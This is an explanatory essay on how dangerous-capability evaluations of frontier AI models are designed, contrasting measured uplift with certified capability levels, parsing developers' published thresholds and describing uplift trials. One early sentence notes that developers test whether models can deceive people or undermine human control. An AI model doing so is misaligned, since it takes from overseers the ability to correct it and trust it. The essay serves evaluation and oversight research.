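# Measuring gain or certifying a level: two designs for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

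## What is the difference between measuring a gain and certifying a level?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help people cause it. Developers run these tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The tests usually cover automated cyberattacks, AI research that a model conducts on its own, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control over it.

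These tests matter because of safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a developer's safeguards to the capabilities its models reach. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each published one by April 2025. In its framework, the developer describes in advance capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, for instance the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using such weapons. Each such description is a capability threshold. When a model reaches a threshold, some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Either way, the developer has to decide from test results whether the model has reached the threshold.

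A score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) does not by itself establish what a model can do. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that a benchmark result is an inference, because treating the score as evidence of capability assumes something about what being capable means. They add that a model's errors, unlike most human slips, shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context. This is one reason testers work on elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance by varying the prompts, adding tools or using a version of the model that refuses fewer requests.

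Even when the elicitation was good and everyone trusts the score, the tester still needs something to compare it with. The tester can compare performance with the model to performance without it. The difference is a gain, which AI researchers usually call uplift. Measuring it requires a no-model baseline, which is what the same people achieve on the same task without the model under test. Alternatively, the tester can certify a level by comparing performance with a fixed standard, regardless of what people could do without the model. This requires a cut score, the test score that separates "level reached" from "level not reached".

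A gain-based design estimates a gain, and a threshold-certification design tests whether performance is above or below a set level. These names are only descriptive labels, and many real evaluations mix the two designs.

### Four invented results

Suppose a developer runs four tests, each with a different task and different participants. Before each test, the developer sets the required success rate for people using the model at 50%, the point at which it has decided the danger begins. The groups are large enough that chance does not affect the results.

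| Success without the model | Success with the model | Gain | Required 50% reached with the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 points | No |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | Yes |
| 58% | 60% | 2 points | Yes |
| 2% | 4% | 2 points | No |

A rise in the success rate from 5% to 25% and a rise from 40% to 60% are both gains of 20 percentage points. A developer who reported only the gain would describe them identically, even though three quarters of the people in the first test still fail with the model's help and most of the people in the second succeed.

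A test of the level alone would give the same result for a rise from 40% to 60% as for a rise from 58% to 60%, because both end above the required 50%. But in the second case, people had passed the required rate before anyone gave them the model, and the model added almost nothing. Whether such a model should count as dangerous depends on the purpose of safeguards, which statistics can't settle. If safeguards exist to stop a model from making things worse, a gain of two points is a weak reason to require them. If they exist because anything at this level of performance calls for protection, the starting point hardly matters.

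The rise from 2% to 4% doubles the success rate, though it looks harmless because the gain in percentage points is small and the final rate is far below the level to be certified. In relative terms, it is larger than the 1.5-fold rise from 40% to 60% and much smaller than the fivefold rise from 5% to 25%. Someone who says a model "doubled" novices' success may therefore be describing a test in which 96 people out of 100 still failed. A gain needs a stated unit, and the gains in the table are in percentage points.

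Neither number can substitute for the other. A gain of 20 points is compatible with any final level from 20% to 100%, and a final level of 60% is compatible with any gain from zero to 60 points, or with a loss if the model hinders people. A study that publishes both success rates provides data on both the gain and the level, but its designers will usually have planned it to estimate one of them well, and the estimate of the other may be too imprecise to use.

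### The model alone, or a person using it

Who or what takes the test is a separate question, though people often confuse it with this one. In some tests the model works on the tasks by itself and testers score its answers, while in others a person works on them with the model's help and testers score the person. The Frontier Model Forum tells evaluators to consider both what different actors could get out of the model and what the model could do autonomously.

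The confusion is understandable because the best-known way to measure a gain is a trial with human participants, while the best-known way to check a level is to run the model alone on a benchmark and see whether it matches experts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws the same contrast. A benchmark evaluation assesses a model's outputs against a fixed test set, whereas a randomized trial randomly assigns people to work with AI (the assisted arm) or without it (the control arm) and measures the effect of access. This contrast is sound, but the two designs differ in both who takes the test and what the results are compared with.

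Testers can use either design to study people working with a model. To measure a gain, they can compare these people with others who lack the model, as in the simulations described by the Frontier Model Forum, where novices attempt a sequence of steps with and without access. To certify a level, they can compare the assisted novices with a fixed standard, which doesn't require knowing how the novices would have done unaided. For example, the Forum says that if a novice using the model performs well below expert level on key technical tasks, developers may take this as evidence that an important obstacle to causing harm is still in place.

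When a model is tested alone, the natural comparison is with a fixed standard, often the score of human experts on the same questions. A gain is harder to define because there is no person whose performance could improve. The closest equivalent is a comparison between the new model and an older one, which the Forum calls a relative capability assessment. Developers use it to argue that a new model is no more worrying than one they have already judged safe. It measures the difference between the two models, but not how much either adds to what people could do before.

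Conflicting uses of the word "uplift", collected in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, make this worse. A paper from the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. *Principles and Guidelines* also criticizes many capability thresholds for referring to increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work without specifying whether the humans in the comparison already have AI assistance.

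The word "baseline" can also mislead. An expert's score on a test is often called an "expert baseline", but it is not the no-model baseline needed to measure a gain. The experts are different people from the novices whom the model might help, and their score serves as a fixed standard, though where that standard sits depends on which experts the testers recruited. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that claims of "human-level" performance depend on which humans were sampled, often a group that was simply easy to recruit. They propose tying each step of a scale to the share of the world's population that would succeed at tasks of that difficulty.

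Whether evaluators should test the model alone or a person using it depends on how they fear harm could occur. If the model might run a cyberattack unattended, they should test the model alone. If the worry is a novice who seeks advice, the model's own score can overstate the risk, because the novice may not ask for what the model could supply, or understate it, because the novice may catch mistakes the model would have made alone. This choice is separate from the choice between measuring a gain and certifying a level, which has a longer history outside AI.

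### Where the distinction comes from

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities and other mental characteristics with tests. For much of its history, its main customers wanted to select people. *Test Components*, a textbook chapter on how tests are made, traces the standard methods of test construction to selection tests such as IQ measures, whose success led researchers across the social sciences to copy the methods for other purposes. A selection test only has to rank applicants, so it works if it spreads out their scores.

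Robert Glaser, an American psychologist, found this unsatisfactory. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement: Half a Century Wasted*, a retrospective from the educators' association ASCD, recounts that he had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War with methods aimed chiefly at comparing test-takers with one another. An instructor cannot tell from a ranking whether even the best trainee can do the job. In 1962 Glaser and David Klaus gave the example of a machinist, who may be an apprentice, a journeyman or a master. One can list the tasks a person must be able to perform at each grade, and a test can then place someone in a grade without comparing them with anyone else.

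The terms "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced" come from Glaser's 1963 article. In a passage quoted in *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013), he wrote that criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced measures on "a relative standard". Under the first, a score is interpreted by what the test-taker can do; under the second, by how the test-taker compares with others. Ten years later, *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (Dziuban and Vickery, 1973) presented the distinction to teachers in nearly the same form. The practice is older than the terms. During the First World War, the US Army built "trade tests" by analysing the tasks of a job and interviewing experienced workers about the skill it needed (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013).

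James Popham and T. R. Husek pointed out in 1969 that a norm-referenced test needs a spread of scores to rank test-takers, while a criterion-referenced test can be useful without one. If a course has worked, every student may pass the final test. That result can't identify the best student, but it is what the teacher hoped to see. Likewise, a test of whether AI models reach a required level can be useful even if they all reach it or all miss it.

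Fulcher and Svalberg also point out that cut scores were not part of Glaser's original idea. He used "criterion" to mean actual performance in some real activity, and Robert Mager introduced cut scores for mastery in 1962. Later psychometricians came to use "criterion" for the cut score itself, which Fulcher and Svalberg call a corruption of the term. That may be too harsh, because a policy that switches AI safeguards on or off needs a yes or a no, and therefore a cut score. But choosing that score is a separate task from describing the capability that matters, and it cannot fix a poor description. In the invented tests, the 50% is meaningful only if the task resembles what a dangerous person or model would actually have to do.

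Work on measuring change developed alongside work on measuring levels. In *Two Dimensions of Tests* (1974), Ronald Carver distinguished a test's "psychometric" dimension, how well it reflects stable differences between individuals, from its "edumetric" dimension, how well it reflects growth within individuals. Every test does some of both, but designers had mostly judged their tests by the first. In a conference paper the same year, the sociologist Barbara Heyns examined how the choice of metric alters the interpretation of research findings and looked for more valid indicators of change. The rise from 2% to 4% raises the same problem.

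Kirshner and Guyatt (1985) reached a similar view in medicine. In *A methodological framework for assessing health indices*, they distinguished three purposes for quality-of-life questionnaires: to discriminate between people, to predict a prognosis or the result of another test, and to evaluate change over time. The purpose affects every stage of construction, from the first pool of questions to the checks of reliability and validity. They argued that the requirements compete at many of these stages, so improving an instrument for one use may make it worse for another.

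Gain and level do not map neatly onto any of these older pairs. Certifying a level is criterion-referenced in Glaser's sense, but measuring a gain is not norm-referenced, because it aims to find out what the model changed, not how people rank. It descends from Carver's measurement of growth and Kirshner and Guyatt's evaluation of change. In Kirshner and Guyatt's framework, certification is probably closest to prediction. *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?* (Hankins, 2008) summarises the framework and describes predictive instruments as classifying people against an external criterion, for example in screening for a disease.

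### Why a test can suit one purpose and fail another

An example from Hankins illustrates the conflict, although he devised it for a narrower point. Ten imaginary people, each with a somewhat different quality of life, answer two one-question scales that run from 1 to 5. On Scale A their answers cover the whole range. On Scale B eight answer 1, one answers 3 and one answers 5. The two scales agree well by a standard statistic (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet Scale A makes 92.5% of the possible distinctions between people and Scale B makes only 42.5%.

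Scale B is therefore poor for ranking people. But if the only question is whether someone scores 3 or more, and 3 is the right place for the line, Scale B works well, and it doesn't matter that eight people are bunched at the bottom. If all ten people instead receive a treatment and the researcher wants to know whether it helped, Scale B again works poorly. The people who answer 1 actually differ from one another, so some could improve noticeably and still answer 1.

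Wyrwich (2008) replied sharply to Hankins's proposal in *Understanding the role of discriminative instruments in HRQoL research*, objecting that Hankins had not checked the properties the framework actually requires of a discriminating instrument, such as whether people whose condition is stable get much the same result when they retake the test. Wyrwich and Hankins disagreed about how to judge one kind of instrument, but both accepted that different purposes call for different evidence.

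There is also some direct evidence of the conflict. *Test Components* reports a study by the psychologist Scott Meier, who used archival answers to a questionnaire on attitudes to alcohol, given before and after an alcohol education course. He selected questions from it by two sets of rules. Those chosen in the traditional way were more consistent with one another and produced more varied scores, but those chosen for sensitivity to the course were the ones that detected a change. This is a single questionnaire, and attitudes are not skills, but the pattern is what we would expect from Kirshner and Guyatt's argument.

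For AI models, the most common form of the problem is a task that is too hard or too easy. If nearly everyone fails, with or without the model, the test loses information about any improvement, which is called a floor effect. If nearly everyone succeeds, the same loss is called a ceiling effect. Either can ruin the estimate of a gain, but may not matter for certification. If 4% succeed and the required level is 50%, the result is clearly below the level, even if the test provides little information about the model's contribution. Certification is difficult when results are close to the cut score, because a few more or fewer successes would reverse the decision. Even a trial that shows beyond doubt that a model helped people may be too imprecise to distinguish a 48% success rate from a 52% one.

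## Do published danger thresholds ask for a gain or a level?

The wording of a developer's capability thresholds determines whether it has to estimate a gain or decide whether a model has reached a level. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, nine of which contained such thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023.

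A typical threshold is a sentence or two long and has up to three parts. The actor is whoever would do the harmful thing: a novice, a team of experts or the model itself. The outcome is what the actor would achieve. The comparison, which some developers leave out, is the baseline against which they judge the model's contribution. If a threshold has an outcome but no comparison, the developer needs to test the level. A developer whose threshold requires only that the model improve on some baseline needs to measure a gain. Many thresholds combine a level with a gain.

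Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI still used the framework to classify a new model that September. For Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the table below follows the wording METR collected in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In its reports on individual models, Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2.

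| Threshold | Actor | Outcome | Comparison | Gain or level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Obtain and deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential | None named, but the model must "significantly help" | Both |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy a novel weapon | Without the model, the team would need a world-leading specialist | Both |
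| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Both |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model with equipment | The expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model completes the production cycle alone | None named | Both for the expert, level for the model |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI | Gain |
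| Meta, chemical and biological | Groups ranging from low-skilled to expert | Carry out a defined threat scenario | What AI would "uniquely enable" | Both |
| Microsoft, CBRN, High | An expert, or someone of medium skill | Develop and deliver a novel threat (expert) or a known one (medium skill) | "Meaningful uplift", with no baseline named | Gain |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | The model, without step-by-step guidance | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | None named | Level |
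| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers | Work as if each had a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Gain |
| Anthropic, AI research | The model, or AI development as a whole | Replace all research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | For the doubling, the pace without significant AI contributions | Either |

### Why so many thresholds are both

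OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and thereby "enables" them to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what would have happened otherwise, so the phrase describes a gain. But "enables" also implies a level, because it means that novices can create the threat with the model and could not before. A model that raises a novice's chances from hopeless to poor has helped, but it has hardly enabled the novice to create the threat.

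Meta combines gain and level differently. It first describes threat scenarios, each defined by a level that a group reaches, such as small groups with little skill succeeding at complex laboratory work. It then sets its thresholds by how far AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario. Taken literally, "uniquely" is a very demanding comparison, because the threshold would not be reached if there were any other route to the same result, such as a textbook or a competitor's model.

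Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to be about a gain. In the version that METR quotes, Anthropic asked whether a model could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, for instance by speeding up existing processes. Anthropic later changed this wording, then revised the threshold again in May 2026 to better match the threat it had in mind (Anthropic, 2026). The July text describes a well-resourced team that could complete the whole project with the model, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison. A model that only halved the time an expert programme needed might well have crossed the older threshold, but it wouldn't cross the newer one unless it also replaced the specialist.

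CB-1 is harder to classify. Anthropic sets it at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training obtain and deploy a weapon. This could mean a pure gain, which would cover a model that moves novices much closer to a weapon even if nearly all of them still fail, or it could require that some of them succeed. The second reading seems more natural because the text includes deployment, but a company that tested only for the gain would not obviously be breaking its own policy.

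### Cyberattacks and AI research

OpenAI's two thresholds for cyberattacks call for different tests. The High level, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concerns a model that removes "existing bottlenecks", which is a comparison with the present. The Critical level contains no comparison. When OpenAI placed its model Astra at that level in September 2026, it said in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A tester can check that claim without knowing what hackers can do without Astra.

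A reason for this lies in OpenAI's general definitions, which reserve High for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks and Critical for those that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. If nobody could do something before, the success rate without the model is zero, so the gain equals the level. But it is hard to decide what counts as new. Skilled people already find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so the new element in OpenAI's description must be the breadth of the attack or the absence of human guidance, and a test would have to cover these.

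Anthropic's July 2026 table has no cyber threshold, but its threshold for AI research can be met by either a level or a gain. A model reaches the level if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The gain is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, provided automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this means twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers. It also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen. On 10 November 2026 it declared the threshold met based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, according to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

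### One sentence, several tests

Let p₀ be the share of actors who reach the outcome without the model, and p₁ the share who reach it with the model. A test of the level checks whether p₁ is at least some cut score c, and a test of the gain checks whether p₁ − p₀ is at least some amount d. The strict reading of "enables" requires both that p₁ be at least c and that p₀ be no higher than b, a rate low enough to count as "could not do it before".

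Suppose c is 50% and b is 10%. Any model that meets both conditions produces a gain of at least 40 points, but a model can produce a gain of 40 points without meeting both. A rise from 5% to 45% ends below c, and a rise from 30% to 70% starts above b.

The four invented results from the previous section show how much depends on the reading:

| Reading of the threshold | 5% to 25% | 40% to 60% | 58% to 60% | 2% to 4% |
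|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of at least 50% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gain of at least 15 points | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Level of at least 50% and gain of at least 15 points | No | Yes | No | No |
| Level of at least 50%, and at most 10% without the model | No | No | No | No |

A tester who looked only at the level or only at the gain would ignore half of a sentence like OpenAI's. The last two readings both cover the whole sentence, but they give different results for the rise from 40% to 60%. On the strict reading, the model enabled nobody in the relevant sense, because two people in five could already succeed. That is surprising for a model that raised the share who succeed from a minority to a majority, which suggests that developers who write "enables" probably mean the looser reading and should say so.

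The result also depends on the date of the baseline. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI. A developer could instead compare each new model with the tools already on the market, including other AI models. Six successive releases that each add 8 percentage points would then raise the success rate from 5% to 53% without any of them reaching a required gain of 15 points.

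Anthropic's policy partly guards against this kind of drift. The company may argue that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to existing risk.

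### What a tester has to add

To test one of these thresholds, an evaluator has to choose a population. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of basic technical training. That covers both a biologist with three years of laboratory experience and a programmer with none. Without a model, they would have very different success rates on a biological task, and a model might help one much more than the other. OpenAI's "basic relevant technical background" narrows the group but leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant.

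The tester also has to choose what success rate counts as reaching the threshold, because a test can only show that some share of a particular group did something under particular conditions, not that "novices" can do it. Setting the line at half could be far too lenient. If a thousand people made an attempt, a rise from 2% to 4%, still far below half, would mean 20 more successes.

None of the biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft gives a number for the size of the gain. Microsoft, for example, has four tiers, from low to critical. A model is in the medium tier if it gives an expert "some assistance" with a known threat, and in the high tier if it gives an expert "meaningful uplift" with a novel threat. For the critical tier, the uplift is again "meaningful", but the threat is "highly dangerous", so the top two tiers differ mainly in the outcome.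 A tester could learn from these tiers which tasks to set, but not how large a difference to look for.

A filled-in threshold might require that, among science graduates without laboratory experience, at least 50% complete the task within a month using the model and at most 10% do so with the tools of 2021. Its advantage over "meaningful" is that people can object to each number. Testers who disagreed about the numbers could still agree on whether the model had met them.

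### How firmly the wording binds a company

The vagueness goes well beyond the word "meaningful". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, either quantitative or qualitative.

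These percentages call for some caution. The criteria follow earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the auditors, and they reward written commitments, whatever the company does in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their comparison between companies is more informative. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas they examined. Developers therefore can't fix their thresholds just by copying a competitor.

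Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while these risks are still poorly understood. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. This is a fair argument against fixing the test years in advance, since a test that is hard today may be trivial for the next model. But a company can leave the choice of test open and still announce what success rate among novices it would regard as too high, so the argument is much weaker against fixing the standard.

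The problem with leaving the standard open became clear in February 2026. Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Regulators have so far left most of these choices to the companies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to define tiers of risk. According to the text that METR reproduces, these tiers must refer to model capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. None of these conditions sets a baseline, so a signatory could define a tier as a gain or as a level.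 The most important condition here is measurability, which "meaningful uplift" does not seem to meet without further definition.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The possibility of a fine gives companies a reason to word their thresholds vaguely, because it would be easier to prove in court that a company had ignored a 50% success rate than that it had ignored "significant" help.

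### Starting from the expected harm

Stelling and colleagues recommend deriving the missing numbers from the harm that a developer is prepared to risk. The developer first states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. It then uses a model of how the harm would come about to translate this tolerance into thresholds for things it can measure, such as test results, and pairs each threshold with a required strength of safeguards. They argue that a developer without an explicit tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that level or notice when it changes.

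As a simplified example, suppose that N groups attempt an attack over some period, each success causes harm H, and a model raises their success rate from p₀ to p₁. The model adds expected harm of N × (p₁ − p₀) × H. If the developer will accept at most T in additional expected harm, the largest tolerable gain, p₁ − p₀, is T / (N × H). With invented figures of 20 attempts per decade, 1,000 deaths per success and a tolerance of 100 additional expected deaths per decade, that gain is 100 / 20,000, or half a percentage point.

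On this calculation, a rise from 2% to 4% is as bad as a rise from 58% to 60%, because both add the same number of successes, so the level doesn't matter. The level does matter if the developer limits the total expected harm, N × p₁ × H, instead of the harm that the model adds. The expected-harm approach can therefore supply a number for either design, but it gives no reason to prefer one design over the other. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold concerns "additional" expected harm, though it gives no figure for what scale counts as severe.

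The tolerable gain may also be too small to detect. A trial would need roughly 14,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% at the usual 5% significance level. The inputs are also largely guesswork. Nobody knows how many groups will attempt an attack, and an estimate that is ten times too low makes the tolerable gain ten times too large. The model might also lead more people to try, in which case even an estimate that was correct before its release would be too low. The calculation is therefore probably better for exposing a company's assumptions than for producing a precise threshold.

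In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Companies could compare perplexity scores without recruiting novices or agreeing on how many attacks to expect. But a perplexity threshold would set a level without specifying who would act or what harm would result, so someone would still have to show at what score a model becomes able to help a novice build a weapon or to run a cyberattack by itself.

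## How does a gain-based evaluation work, and where does it break down?

Measuring a gain means comparing what people achieve with a model to what they would have achieved without it, but evaluators can't observe both for the same person at the same time. A novice who finishes a task with a model's help might have finished it anyway. Evaluators therefore compare two groups, one with the model and one without. They assign people to the groups at random so that talent, patience and prior knowledge balance out on average, which lets them attribute a large enough difference in results to the model.

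The largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked there, about half with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and half with only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

### From recruitment to estimate

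Evaluators first decide whom to recruit. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They stood in for real attackers, because people who want to build a weapon don't volunteer for paid research. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the problems described by 16 people who had run or were running such trials. Recruitment was one of the main problems, because students and professionals differ from real attackers in motives, incentives and constraints.

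Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected little gain from someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might gain a great deal six months later. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. This narrows the differences but is not enough to make a beginner a practised user.

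An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the assisted arm and 76 to the control arm. Both arms could search the web, watch videos and read forums. The assisted arm could also use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The gain is measured against whatever the control arm may use. Here that was the internet without AI, and the gain would have been different if the control arm had already used AI.

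Keeping the control arm from using AI is difficult. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues contrasted the problem with a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually have no way to get the drug. Anyone can open a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues therefore supplied the laptops, blocked AI sites and messaging, and forbade participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions. Four people in the control arm still admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed also proposed an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants could admit using AI without penalty so that the researchers could exclude their data.

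The task was a set of five laboratory exercises that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Before the trial began, the researchers registered success in all three exercises of a "core sequence" as their main outcome. They left buying materials and setting up a laboratory out of the task. Every trial has to narrow its task somehow, and one of the interviewed practitioners warned that finding no gain on one route to harm doesn't rule out a gain on routes nobody studied.

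Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both arms, so the assessors who scored them could not tell who had used AI. But the participants knew. If they expect the model to help, they may work harder or give up less easily, and researchers call the result an expectancy effect. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without the models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with the models became less convinced that it did.

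Finally, the researchers subtract the control arm's success rate from the assisted arm's. In the Cambridge trial, the main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Excluding them would have limited the comparison to people who persisted, and whether people persist may depend on whether the model is helping them.

### Parallel groups and crossover designs

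In a trial with parallel groups, each person works either with the model or without it. In a crossover design, each person does both, in random order. This compares each participant with herself, which removes most of the variation due to talent.

A crossover trial can need far fewer participants than a trial with two parallel arms. Suppose scores vary between people with variance σ², and a person's scores with and without the model have correlation ρ. With N people split equally between two parallel arms, the estimated average gain has variance 4σ²/N. With N people in a crossover trial, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N. The crossover trial therefore needs only (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people for the same precision. If ρ is 0.7, the ratio is 0.15, so 15 people can replace 100.

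When each participant works both with and without the model, those who start with it carry what they learned into their unaided work. Suppose 10% of novices succeed unaided and 30% succeed with the model, a true gain of 20 points, and unaided practice doesn't help anyone later. If 20% of those who start with the model later succeed alone, the unaided success rate averaged over both orders is 15%, so the estimated gain shrinks to 15 points. This error understates the danger of a model that teaches people something lasting, and recruiting more participants doesn't reduce it.

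A crossover design tests each participant both with and without the AI model. Drug researchers who use this design can wait until one treatment has left the body before starting the next, but participants in an AI evaluation keep what they learned in the first condition. The tester also needs two sets of equally difficult tasks, because a participant who has solved a task once is no longer a novice at it. A crossover design is therefore best for short, separate tasks, such as fixing unrelated software bugs, where doing one helps little with the next. For eight weeks of laboratory work, the only sensible choice is parallel groups, in which each participant works under just one condition.

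### Points or multiples

Let p₀ again be the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. The absolute difference is p₁ − p₀, and the ratio is p₁/p₀. Two invented models show how the choice between them can reverse a ranking:

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4.0 |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 1.7 |

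Model A is much more helpful when measured by the ratio, but Model B is more helpful by the difference. In 1,000 attempts, Model A would add 60 successes and Model B would add 200, so a developer who cares about expected harm should look at the difference.

People who prefer ratios can reply that no trial reproduces the success rate of real attackers. If the true rate without a model is one in 10,000, a gain of six percentage points is out of the question, but a fourfold increase might carry over to real attacks. It might not if the model quadruples success on a classroom exercise but doesn't help with the obstacles that defeat real attackers. The trial can't show which measure carries over.

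Ratios have two further weaknesses. They cannot exceed 1/p₀, so if 78% of the control arm succeeds, even a model that makes everyone succeed has a ratio of only 1.28. They are also unstable when few people succeed. In the Cambridge trial, four people completed the core sequence with the models and five without them, for a ratio of 0.79. If three fewer people had succeeded in the control arm, the ratio would have been almost 2, while the difference would have moved only from −1.4 to +2.6 percentage points. Publishing both groups' success rates lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

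### Are differences between scores too unreliable?

Some studies test people both before and after the treatment. *Pretest-posttest designs and measurement of change* (Dimitrov and Rumrill, 2003) describes a randomized version in which only one of two groups receives the treatment, and the researcher can compare the groups' average gains. Dimitrov and Rumrill warn that taking the first test can change how people respond to the treatment. They also regard maturation, meaning changes in the participants during the experiment, as a major problem. That seems too pessimistic when people are assigned to the groups at random, since ordinary learning over eight weeks should affect both groups similarly.

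Psychometricians have a more fundamental worry about gain scores, which concerns their reliability. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects true differences between people, the rest being measurement error. Let X be the score before and Y the score after, with standard deviations s_X and s_Y, reliabilities r_XX and r_YY, and a correlation r_XY. If the errors on the two tests are unrelated, the reliability of the gain Y − X is

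r_D = (s_X² r_XX + s_Y² r_YY − 2 s_X s_Y r_XY) / (s_X² + s_Y² − 2 s_X s_Y r_XY)

The numerator is the variance of people's true gains, and the denominator is the variance of their observed gains. If both tests have the same variance, the formula shortens to

r_D = ((r_XX + r_YY)/2 − r_XY) / (1 − r_XY)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the gain score is (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 0.33. Two thirds of the variance in gain scores is then noise, even though each test is fairly reliable. Subtraction removes the stable ability that both tests measure but leaves the errors of both.

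Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, examined the methods then available for estimating change. They recommended procedures for answering research questions and making personnel decisions without estimating a change score for any individual.

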